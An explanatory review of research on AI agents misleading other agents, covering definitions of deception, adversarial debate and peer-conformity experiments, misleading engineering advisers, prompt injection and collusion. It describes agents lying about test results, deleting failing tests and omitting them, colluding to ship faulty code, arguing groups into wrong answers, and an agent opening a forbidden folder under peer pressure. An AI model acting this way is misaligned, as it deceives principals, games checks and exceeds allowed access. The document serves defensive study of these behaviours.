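# When one AI agent misleads another: mechanisms, adversarial tests and defences

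## What it means for one AI agent to mislead another

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by sending messages and using tools, for example to search files or run code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Several agents that exchange messages make up a multi-agent system. Some of these systems serve a single principal and split a long job among specialists. In others, each agent has its own principal, as when two people's assistants negotiate a meeting time. In both kinds of system, an agent depends on what its peers tell it, so a peer can do damage by giving it false or one-sided information.

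*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) traces the problem to information asymmetry, where one party to a joint decision knows something relevant that the other does not. In the standard example from economics, the seller of a used car knows its condition and has reason to make it look better than it is, so the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it. Agents that act for different people can be in the same position, as can agents on one team if an untrusted outsider supplied one of them.

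### Who can talk to whom

A software team might have three agents: a planner that breaks a customer's request into steps, a coder that writes the program, and a reviewer that decides whether the program may ship. The team's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Engineers draw it as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a line for each channel. Three topologies are common.

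In a chain, each agent receives the previous agent's output and passes its own to the next. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) includes a chain that runs from design to code to review to test, with no coordinator and no path back to earlier agents. The reviewer sees only what the coder sends. In a star, a central agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks and combines the answers, and the other agents communicate only with it. If the planner is the orchestrator, the coder's claims reach the reviewer only when the planner passes them on. In a fully connected team, every agent can message every other. The reviewer can then ask the planner whether the coder's account is right, but the coder can also try to influence them both. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes fully connected groups as quick to agree but vulnerable to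 adversarial members. *Topology Matters* (2025), which measures how private data leaks between agents, treats the fully connected graph as the one with the most room for information to spread.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the authority to decide as a separate part of the design from the channels between agents. For each kind of decision, the designers name either one agent or a rule for combining several answers, such as a vote or an average. Two teams with identical channels can therefore differ in what a misleading agent has to achieve. For example, a misleading coder only has to fool the reviewer if the reviewer alone approves the work, but it needs one vote besides its own if all three agents vote.

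### Adversarial tests and threat models

In an adversarial test, researchers have one agent try to mislead others and observe what it gets them to believe or do. The misleading agent is the adversary, and any agent it tries to influence is a target agent. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), for example, the researchers told one agent to stay in its usual role while manipulating the others into a chosen harmful action. They tried each agent as the adversary in turn, leaving out the trivial cases in which the adversary could carry out the action itself. In a similar test of the software team, the coder would keep writing code while trying to get a flawed program past the reviewer.

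A result from such a test means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what it knows, and what it can and cannot do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the attacker's position and persistence. An attacker may be an outsider who can only plant content where an agent will read it, a user with limited legitimate access, or a supplier who corrupts a model or tool before it arrives. The attack may be a single attempt or a campaign over many sessions.

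*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) gives an example of a threat model in which the adversary is a member of the team. The attacker controls one or more agents and aims to make the whole system give a wrong final answer. The attacker may or may not know the rule that combines the agents' answers, or which language model the manager agent runs on. Developers sometimes publish both. In a threat model for the coder, the coder's goal might be to get the reviewer to approve a flawed program. It has the reviewer's checklist and can send the reviewer messages, but it cannot change the test logs. If it could change the logs, the experiment would test something different, because the coder would have little need to persuade the reviewer.

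### Deception as a causal game

None of this settles what counts as misleading. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition exact enough for a program to check. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, where some of the variables are agents' decisions and payoffs. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ when three things hold:

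1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) tests for intention by asking whether the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain anyway. If so, it intended the outcome. Requiring intention excludes accidental misleading from the definition.

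The worked example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows its own type and T does not. S either defends or retreats; T sees this and then attacks or holds off. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. S earns 2 if T holds off, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending for a strong S and retreating for a weak one. A weak S therefore faces these payoffs:

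| Weak sender's action | T attacks | T holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 0 | 2 |

Suppose T attacks only when it sees a retreat. A weak S gets 1 if it honestly retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends. A strong S defends anyway and gets 3. T therefore sees a defence every time and learns nothing about S's strength, but it has no better policy, because sparing every defender gets it 0.9 on average and attacking every defender gets it 0.1. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Compared with honest play, the bluff raises S's average payoff from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers T's from 1 to 0.9.

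In a round where S is weak, T does not attack. T would also hold off if it had observed that S was strong, but it would attack if it had observed that S was weak, so by the behavioural test T falsely believes that S is strong. The test for intention fixes T's choice so that T never attacks. A weak S would then retreat, since that gives it 3 instead of 2, so in the actual game it defends only because of the effect on T. S defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type. This is still deception, because the definition requires only that S not hold the belief it causes in T, even if S doesn't hold the opposite belief either.

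With patches in place of armies, the game describes a coder that submits every patch with the same assurance, sound or not, to a reviewer who knows that nine in ten are sound. The reviewer does best to approve every patch, even though one in ten approvals is a mistake. A second game from Sahbane and colleagues shows the same result for a source of advice. T bets on one of three numbers that only S can see, and in about a tenth of rounds S earns more if T bets on a particular wrong one. T still does best to follow S's report every time. A rational target will therefore keep listening to a generally useful source that occasionally deceives it.

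The definition also covers agents that make claims without caring whether they are true. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one agent submit vulnerable code to another for review. Some submitting agents made claims about the deployment that they had no way of knowing, such as which traffic a load balancer (the component that spreads requests over several servers) would admit, and the reviewer repeated these as fact. Nothing in the materials contradicted the claims, so the researchers' scorer did not count them as false. Under the causal-game definition, any that were untrue could still count as deception, because an agent that would make a claim whether or not it was true does not believe it.

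### Definitions that leave intention out

The payoffs are given in the war game but not for a language model, and researchers dispute whether a model has beliefs or intentions at all. Many therefore define misleading by what the message does. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) run experiments on negotiation, debate and office tasks. They define manipulation as any influence that works by "distorting, withholding, or structuring information" and so leaves the target less able to make an informed decision. They treat it as a property of outputs and make no claim about what the model intends.

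They credit the definition to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with human targets, which words it more strictly. The study defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. It also separates process harm, which exists as soon as someone tries to bypass another's reasoning, from outcome harm, which requires that the attempt work and leave the target worse off. The same distinction applies to an adversarial test, where researchers can count the coder's misleading messages or the reviewer's wrong approvals, and a rise in one need not mean a rise in the other.

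Judging whether a decision was informed requires a standard, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) supplies one for agents that choose on a user's behalf. The researchers first work out which option is best given only the user's constraints, the user's preferences and the authorised sources. They then add manipulative content and see which option the agent picks. The decision counts as informed only if the agent still picks the best option. The researchers also check whether the agent's reasons rest on authorised evidence, which catches an agent that reaches the right answer on bad grounds. For the reviewer, the test is whether it would have approved the program based on the specification and the test logs alone.

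Other functional definitions add conditions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require that the system systematically produce false beliefs in others as a means to something other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires that the sender stand to gain from the target's action, that the action be reasonable given what the target now believes, and that this belief differ from the sender's own. In one of its examples, a language model prompts another, which then draws a conclusion the first does not share and acts in the first one's favour. Because the survey's definition compares the target's belief with the sender's belief instead of with the facts, it can count a case as deception even when the target's belief is true. Suppose the coder misreads the log, thinks its tests failed when they passed, and announces that they passed. This is deception under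 the survey's definition but not under the causal-game definition, because the reviewer ends up with a true belief.

### What each approach gains and loses

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the choices in defining manipulation along four axes. The paper focuses on human targets, but the axes also apply to AI agents with some adjustment.

A system has an incentive to influence the target when doing so would raise its reward in training. A coder whose training rewards approvals has this incentive, though it may never act on it. Intent requires something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. Covertness is how unaware the target is of the attempt to change its mind. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, because influence the target knows about is persuasion if the target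 accepts it and coercion if it does not. Harm is how much worse the target fares than it would have otherwise, so someone has to choose the baseline for comparison. When the target is an agent, such as a reviewer, it has little to lose itself, and the harm falls instead on the principal who receives a faulty program.

Definitions differ mainly in whether they require intent. If a definition requires it, testers have to measure intent, and there is no agreed way to do that. A definition that omits intent also covers accidents, such as a system that makes one covert and harmful move while exploring at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which two coin flips fill in the blanks of a sentence and produce a declaration that the speaker will trade on inside information and will not admit it to the user. The sentence reads like a plan to deceive,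 but nothing in the mechanism that produced it is aimed at influencing anyone's beliefs.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how hard it is to establish intent. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned a habit that works, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To tell a habit from a bluff, researchers need to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour follows the target's beliefs. Few experiments on language models do this carefully.

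Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is being deceptive. When a prompt from a well-known honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard with a security breach to hide, the model answered with stage directions about its own posture, as if writing fiction. Gemini almost always dropped a character from that test when told it could stop role-playing. A plainer prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, a rival model, was much harder to undo, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed. A tester who gives the coder a false fact without marking it as false may therefore have built an agent that is mistaken rather than deceptive.

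In an adversarial test, the misleading agent usually misleads because a researcher told it to. A functional score is still the right way to measure how well the reviewer copes, because approving a faulty program is the same failure whether or not the coder intended to mislead. But the score can't show whether coders will mislead without being told to. The causal-game test is also better for predicting what an agent will do next, since an agent that misleads because of the effect on the reviewer should change tactics when the reviewer grows sceptical, while one acting out of habit should not.

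Researchers have tried two compromises. Smith, Guo and colleagues count a statement as false when the documents in the scenario contradict it, and afterwards ask the sender whether it said anything it believed to be false. Among agents instructed to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%, so a measure of lying that relies on confession over-represents the models that confess. The survey *AI Deception* instead proposes three observable signs that a false signal is strategic: it becomes more likely as the sender's reward for it grows, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled trials show that it changes what the receiver does. This method doesn't require a confession, but it needs many trials and cannot classify a single message.

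### Four cases

The definitions classify some ordinary events differently. The four messages below, which the coder might send to the reviewer, are each shown with their classification under the causal-game definition, their classification under Zaman and colleagues' functional definition read literally, and the result of checking the statement against the record.

| Case | Causal game | Functional | Fact check |
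|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the coder tested an old copy of the program and reports that the tests passed | No deception | Misleading | False |
| Relayed lie: the coder's principal invents a completed security audit, and the coder passes the news on | None by the coder; deception by the principal | Misleading | False |
| Deliberate lie: the tests failed, and the coder reports a pass to win approval | Deception | Misleading | False |
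| Selective report: the coder truthfully reports 40 passes and omits the two failing tests it deleted | Deception, if the reviewer infers that nothing failed | Misleading | True |

Definitions of deception that look only at effects can include honest mistakes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recalls that philosophers criticised the traditional definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, for this reason. Read literally, the functional definition has the same problem, since the coder's stale report distorts the facts and spoils the reviewer's decision. The causal-game definition excludes this case because the coder believes its own report. The reviewer is equally wrong whether the coder is mistaken or deceptive, but the remedy differs. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from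 adversarial ones. Re-running the tests will generally expose a faulty coder, but an adversary may prepare for the re-run.

In the relayed lie, who is deceiving depends largely on whether the coder believes the claim. If it believes the audit took place, the principal is the deceiver and the coder is the channel. If it knows that no audit took place, it is lying. A coder might also forward whatever its principal says without taking a view. Such a coder does not believe the claim, so whether it deceives depends on its intention. If it would forward the message as instructed even if the reviewer's approval were already certain, it did not intend to cause the approval and has deceived nobody. The functional definition is quicker to apply, but it identifies the coder as the deceiver, which may be wrong. Tracing the claim back to the principal requires its provenance, a record of where it came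 from and who passed it on.

A deliberate lie counts as deception under every definition if the target believes it. If the reviewer reads the logs and disbelieves the coder, the reviewer forms no false belief, so under the causal-game definition the coder only attempted to deceive.

The selective report is the most instructive of the four. Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. The causal-game definition handles this case well because it does not depend on assertion, and true statements can produce a false belief as readily as false ones. A scorer that checks statements against documents does not flag the message.

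The causal-game definition also fails if the case changes slightly. If the coder recommends a software library by listing its three real advantages and none of its drawbacks, the reviewer may hold no identifiable false belief and still choose worse than it would have with the full list. Only the functional definition covers this, under "withholding". But every summary leaves something out, so applying that definition requires someone to judge what the reviewer needed to know.

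### Persuasion, prompt injection and collusion

Honest persuasion gives the target arguments to weigh, while coercion threatens it with bad consequences. Smith, Guo and colleagues tried to study persuasion, deception and coercion separately, but agents told to persuade also deceived. Although the persuasion instructions forbade fabrication, in settings where one agent sought another's approval, 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when nobody had asked for undue influence.

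Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It differs from misleading in the fault it exploits. A misled reviewer still follows its principal's rules but has the wrong facts, whereas a reviewer that obeys a comment hidden in the source code is following someone other than its principal. Keeping instructions separate from data helps against the hidden comment but not against a false test report. Some messages combine features of both. If the coder falsely announces that the planner has waived the review, the lie works by making an order look legitimate. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of attacks on multi-agent systems, classifies attacks by whether they enter through the prompt, the agents' environment or a compromised agent. Under that scheme, the coder's false waiver is an attack by an agent, even though it resembles an injection.

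Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Colluders need not deceive each other. If a coder and a reviewer agree to ship a faulty program, they deceive the planner and the principal, but each knows what the other is doing. Collusion and deception often occur together, since colluding agents may want to mislead a third. An experiment that records only approvals will confuse the two by counting a colluding reviewer as one that was deceived.

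## Arguing a group of agents into a wrong answer

An agent can mislead a group without hidden text, stolen passwords or altered records. It joins a discussion, picks a wrong answer and argues for it. Researchers usually study this in multi-agent debate, a procedure that developers use to get better answers from several language models than from one. It has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
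2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent gives a revised answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the group's answer.

Suppose the planner, the coder and the reviewer debate whether a program has a security flaw. It does, and the coder is the misleading agent. At first the coder answers that the program is safe while the other two find the flaw, so the vote is two to one for the correct answer. The coder then explains, confidently and at length, why no attacker could reach the flaw. If the reviewer accepts this, the vote becomes two to one for the wrong answer, and in the next round the planner reads both other agents arguing against it.

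An adversary can damage a group's vote even if it convinces nobody. Suppose each honest agent is independently right 80% of the time. A majority vote among three of them is right 90% of the time. If an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the group is right only when both remaining agents are, which is 64% of the time. If the adversary's argument also gives each of those two a one in ten chance of abandoning a right answer, the figure falls to 52%. Comparing an honest group with an infiltrated one therefore measures the lost vote and the persuasion together. To isolate the persuasion, researchers have to compare the infiltrated group's answers before and after the discussion.

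### The first debate attacks

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons. They used the debate format that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, with three agents, three rounds and one adversary. They gave the adversary a wrong answer to defend and reminded it after every round not to change its answer. The questions came from MMLU (a broad exam), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a medical entrance exam and a legal reasoning test. The adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40% compared with an all-honest debate.

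They measure persuasion by two changes between the first round and the last, with the adversary present in both rounds. One is the change in majority-vote accuracy. The other is the change in agreement with the adversary, which is the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer, averaged over all questions. A persuasive adversary lowers accuracy and raises agreement. The table gives both changes in percentage points for two of the question sets.

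| Model | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Agreement, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, MMLU | Agreement, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | +40.1 | −29.6 | +27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | +32.9 | −25.4 | +39.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | +17.7 | −23.2 | +20.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | +19.4 | −8.6 | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −10.4 | −6.0 | −10.0 |

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, largely resisted the adversary. Its agreement with the adversary fell on all four question sets, which means honest agents that started with the adversary's answer tended to drop it. Its accuracy also fell on MMLU. Because agreement with the adversary fell there too, persuasion does not explain the drop in accuracy, which may be chance given samples of 100 questions.

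The researchers then varied the set-up on TruthfulQA. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had moved to the wrong answer did not move back. Groups of up to six agents ended with higher accuracy than groups of three, as expected when each vote has less weight, but their accuracy still dropped from round to round. Warning the agents that one participant might be an adversary helped most models but not all. Better arguments had some effect even on GPT-4o. When the adversary drafted several arguments and used the one that a second model ranked highest, the group's accuracy fell 5 points over the debate instead of rising 2.6.

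*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) reaches similar conclusions. A single adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Choosing the best of several drafts strengthened the attack, as did letting the adversary look up documents, even poor ones. Extra agents, extra rounds and simple warnings did not reliably protect the group. The agreement with the 2024 results supports the mechanism, but such wide ranges give little indication of how much a stronger model would resist.

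### One truth against one falsehood

In a debate, an agent can be swayed by the adversary's argument, the honest agents' replies and pressure to agree with the majority. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) reduced the debate to one exchange. One agent received the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and defended it forcefully. A third, the judge, read both in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The study tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each playing all three roles.

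The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each question by the judge's confidence, so that a confident mistake counts for more:

weighted rate = (sum of confidence over the judge's mistakes) ÷ (sum of confidence over all questions)

Suppose a judge answers four questions, getting three right with confidence 0.5 and one wrong with confidence 0.9. The plain error rate is 25%, and the confidence-weighted rate is 0.9 ÷ 2.4, or 37.5%. Confidence here combines the judge's own rating with the probability the model assigns to its choice. Both measures can diverge from accuracy. For example, Phi-4 14B, one of the two largest models in the study, rated itself fairly confident even when it was wrong.

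Both debaters had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers give the judge too little information and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those written as traps.

Only the falsehood's defender could be forceful, which gave the falsehood an advantage. The experiment also did not test what the judge would have answered without reading any arguments. TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions that models tend to share, so some of the overrides may be errors the judge would have made anyway. Since there are only two answers, a judge guessing at random would have an override rate of 50%.

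*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did check whether the model would have given the wrong verdict without the attack. The attacker uses two agents, which debate a claim to produce a persuasive false passage. A fact-checking model then receives the passage as evidence. On four sets of claims, Qwen3-32B returned the attacker's verdict in 98.8% of 800 attempts. The researchers re-ran 487 trials without the passage and estimated that the model would have given the attacker's verdict anyway in 23.5% of cases. Excluding such cases gave a success rate of 99.0%, so errors the model would have made anyway do not explain the result.

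The fact-checker saw only the claim and the false passage, with no rebuttal from another agent and no second source to consult, which probably explains much of the attack's success. The result applies to systems that pass along whatever evidence they receive. It doesn't show that the same passage would persuade the fact-checker if an informed opponent argued against it. In a further 800 attempts, with a common defence switched on, the success rate was 98.3%. Of the 24 failures in all 1,600 attempts, 11 occurred because the attacker's own agent refused to argue for a clear falsehood about health.

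### One decider and five peers

In many systems, an assistant asks other agents for their views and then decides on its principal's behalf, instead of holding a vote. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, using one deciding agent and five peers. Each peer gave an answer and a reason, normally one sentence long. Honest peers tried to solve the problem. The adversaries in a trial all argued for the same wrong option, so they looked to the decider like agents that had reached the same conclusion separately. The decider read the five messages in random order, without names or titles, and answered once.

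The tasks were multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a hard exam with ten options per question. MetaTool tests whether a model can recognise when it needs an external tool and choose the right one. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about two people, which come in a clear version that states the answer and an ambiguous version where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The six deciders were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Gemma3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ko and colleagues later added o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, and used GPT-4o for its adversaries.

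The number of adversaries had the largest effect. The table shows the decider's accuracy (%) on the BBQ questions about race and ethnicity.

| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen2.5 7B, ambiguous | GPT-4o, ambiguous | o4-mini, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 94 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 3 | 79 | 88 | 67 | 79 | 88 |
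| 4 | 64 | 47 | 55 | 60 | 83 |
| 5 | 35 | 24 | 28 | 52 | 72 |

The stronger models ignored one or two adversaries but yielded once adversaries were the majority. The weaker Qwen model's accuracy fell from the first adversary on. Gemma3 12B did worst, scoring below 10% on every type of BBQ question when all five peers were adversaries. GPT-4o and o4-mini resisted a unanimous group better when the story stated the answer, though GPT-4o still got almost half of these questions wrong.

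Ko and colleagues call this social conformity, after Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. When the researchers asked one decider to explain its choice, it said it had followed the majority. The comparison with people needs some care, because the instructions told the decider to base its choice on the other agents' responses and, in the main experiments, not to explain its reasons. A decider that goes along with five unanimous peers is therefore partly doing what its principal asked. It also had no warning that any of them might be dishonest, and five independent, honest peers who agree are usually right.

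Honest peers helped GPT-4o on the exam questions. Its accuracy on the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro was 47% alone and 54% with five honest peers. With two adversaries among the five it was 48%, still no worse than working alone, but it fell to 41% with three and 20% with five. A decider that discounted its peers enough to resist three or five adversaries would have lost most of what it gained from five honest peers.

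Peers can also change an agent's answer without giving any reasons. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o agents answered questions alone and then either reconsidered alone or saw their peers' answers. Among agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing only what the peers had chosen. Some of these switches corrected errors and others introduced them. Having agents reconsider alone is a control that matters for debate experiments generally, because some agents change their answers whenever they are asked to reconsider, and in a simple before-and-after comparison those changes would be wrongly attributed to the adversary.

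### Capability, length and style

Ko and colleagues next changed which model wrote the false arguments. When Qwen2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions against three adversaries, its accuracy was 30% if they also ran on the 7B model and 23% if they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The 14B model scored 37% against three 7B adversaries and 31% against three 14B ones. The gap was widest on whether a task needs a tool, a yes-or-no question on which random guessing would score about 50%. There the 14B model scored 39% against the 7B adversaries and 9% against the 14B ones.

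They call this perceived expertise. The decider never learned which model wrote which message, so any impression of expertise had to come from the text. The data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that more capable models write better false arguments. The effect also depended on the number of adversaries. Against a single adversary, Qwen2.5 14B scored about 47% on MMLU-Pro whichever of the six models wrote the argument. Adversaries from the decider's own model family sometimes did more harm than GPT-4o, a stronger model from another family, but on MMLU-Pro the difference for the smaller Qwen decider was under three points.

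An agent can also be persuasive without being accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three honest models discuss photographs of plants and recorded whose reasoning each model cited when it changed its verdict. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited it 324 times as the reason for a change. A group that defers to whichever agent sounds most confident is therefore vulnerable to an adversary instructed never to change its answer.

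To test the effect of argument length, Ko and colleagues lengthened a single adversary's message from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the clear BBQ questions, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 81% to 72% on gender and from 91% to 81% on race. In one example, the adversary claimed in a long message that the story gave too little information, and the decider repeated the claim although the story plainly contained the answer. Length made no difference on the ambiguous BBQ questions, and the same model lost less than two percentage points in every part of MMLU-Pro. Ko and colleagues conclude that one wordy adversary can be as disruptive as several brief ones, but that holds only for the clear BBQ questions.

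This differs from the U-shaped pattern that Agarwal and Khanna found, and the experiments' designs may explain why. They lengthened the true and false arguments together, whereas Ko and colleagues lengthened only the false one, so the adversary wrote far more than any honest peer. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) removes this advantage by giving the adversary the same length limit as the other agents. This design is better for testing the quality of an argument, although a real adversary would write as much as the system allowed.

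Rhetorical style had the least consistent effect. Ko and colleagues had three adversaries appeal to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion, and compared each style with a neutral argument. Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead with rhetoric, and on some questions it did slightly better. Qwen2.5 14B lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries invoked credibility or logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to seven points, but none did so on clear ones. Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to rhetoric, but results from two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

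### A misleading adviser in engineering

Multiple-choice questions let a decider lean on its peers without working anything out. In a calculation the target can check the claim for itself. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, had a leader agent solve such problems with the help of an adviser that was trying to mislead it. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. The main task was to find the pressure lost by water flowing slowly through a pipe:

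ΔP = f · (L/D) · (ρv²/2)

Here L and D are the pipe's length and diameter, ρ is the density of water and v is its speed. In slow, smooth flow, the friction factor f equals 64/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number. The adviser insisted that f is always 25/Re. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the correct loss is 0.32 pascals, but the adviser's formula gives 0.125. Everything else in the adviser's method was correct, so the leader could catch the error only if it knew the right constant.

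The leader accepted the wrong answer in 43% of trials, even though its instructions warned it about misleading advice. Without the warning, it accepted the wrong answer every time. Leaders allowed to write at length rejected the advice more often, in up to 87% of trials, perhaps because they worked out the answer themselves before comparing it with the adviser's.

Subtle errors misled the leader more often than crude ones. In a problem about a loaded beam, the leader nearly always detected when the adviser used the formula for the wrong cross-section, but it was much more likely to miss a formula for the right cross-section with the axes swapped. In simple arithmetic, the adviser succeeded most often, at 50%, on a division problem where the wrong answer looked like a rounded version of the right one. An error that small would often be harmless, so this rate overstates the danger.

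Speaking order also mattered. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the leader never adopted the wrong answer when the honest one spoke first, but when the misleading one spoke first, it did so in 30% of trials in one of the paper's comparisons and 47% in another. Two misleading advisers succeeded less often than one, possibly because they backed each other up too obviously for a wary leader. This doesn't contradict Ko and colleagues' findings, because their decider was not warned and lost honest peers as adversaries were added.

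When Wiesmeier and colleagues gave the leader's role to GPT-4o or o3-mini, the adviser never succeeded. Each model had about 30 trials, so the adviser's true success rate could still be as high as 12%. Although GPT-4o rejected the adviser's answer, it was correct in only 62% of trials.

### The case for debate

Developers adopted debate to help groups find the truth, and an agent that never changes its mind cannot learn from its peers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 56% to 94% after three turns of persuasion towards the right answers, and fell from 56% to 27% after three turns of misleading persuasion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained models to resist misinformation while still accepting corrections.

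Researchers disagree about whether honest debate helps much. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains to voting. If each agent is even slightly more likely to choose the right answer than any other answer, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly pick it. In the paper's mathematical model, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions when each copy corrected its own work alone and 60.7% when the copies debated. Peers' reasons helped no more than irrelevant text did. If this holds generally, a group that debates risks manipulation for little benefit and would do better to vote independently.

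Honest debaters also talk each other out of right answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) told agents that they would be rewarded only for being correct, but switches from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly and in many cases became more frequent.

The best evidence for debate comes from more structured versions. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), agents address advice to particular peers instead of broadcasting their answers to everyone. With Qwen3-30B, this improved both individual answers and the final vote. The paper attributes the improvement to agents examining specific claims instead of drifting towards the majority, which gives a correct minority view a better chance of surviving. The method cannot correct a group in which every agent starts out wrong.

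Much therefore depends on what the honest agents believe before the debate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time, while a wrong majority discouraged agents from correcting themselves. On an easy question, a lone adversary faces a group that already agrees on the right answer. Debate is most useful on hard questions, but it is also easiest to attack there, because some honest agents will already be wrong and the adversary may need only one more vote.

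### Older models and current ones

Most of these experiments used models that developers have long since replaced. In several of the studies, stronger models resisted better. GPT-4o withstood the adversary that misled GPT-3.5, and o3-mini rejected the false friction factor every time. Current models have far more knowledge than any of these, so a single false argument about an exam question or a textbook formula would probably not mislead them.

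However, the same GPT-4o gave way to the unanimous peers in Ko and colleagues' experiment, and so did o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Wiesmeier and colleagues warned the leader, which faced only one adviser and could do the calculation itself and then reconsider. Ko and colleagues gave their decider no warning, told it to rely on its peers and let it answer only once. A model that resists in the first setting may not resist in the second. Greater knowledge also helps little when the target cannot work out the disputed fact, such as what a customer agreed to on the telephone. Such cases are common in office work, but experiments with exam questions provide little evidence about them.

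*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026), a test by the security company Check Point, provides some evidence on newer models. An agent built on a frontier model had to write a financial report that required a file from a forbidden folder. It could read messages from ten scripted teammates. The agent opened the folder 33% of the time when no teammate argued for it, but only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the argument, when teammates did. However, when teammates first promised to obey the rule and then said they had reconsidered and opened the file, the violation rate rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight.

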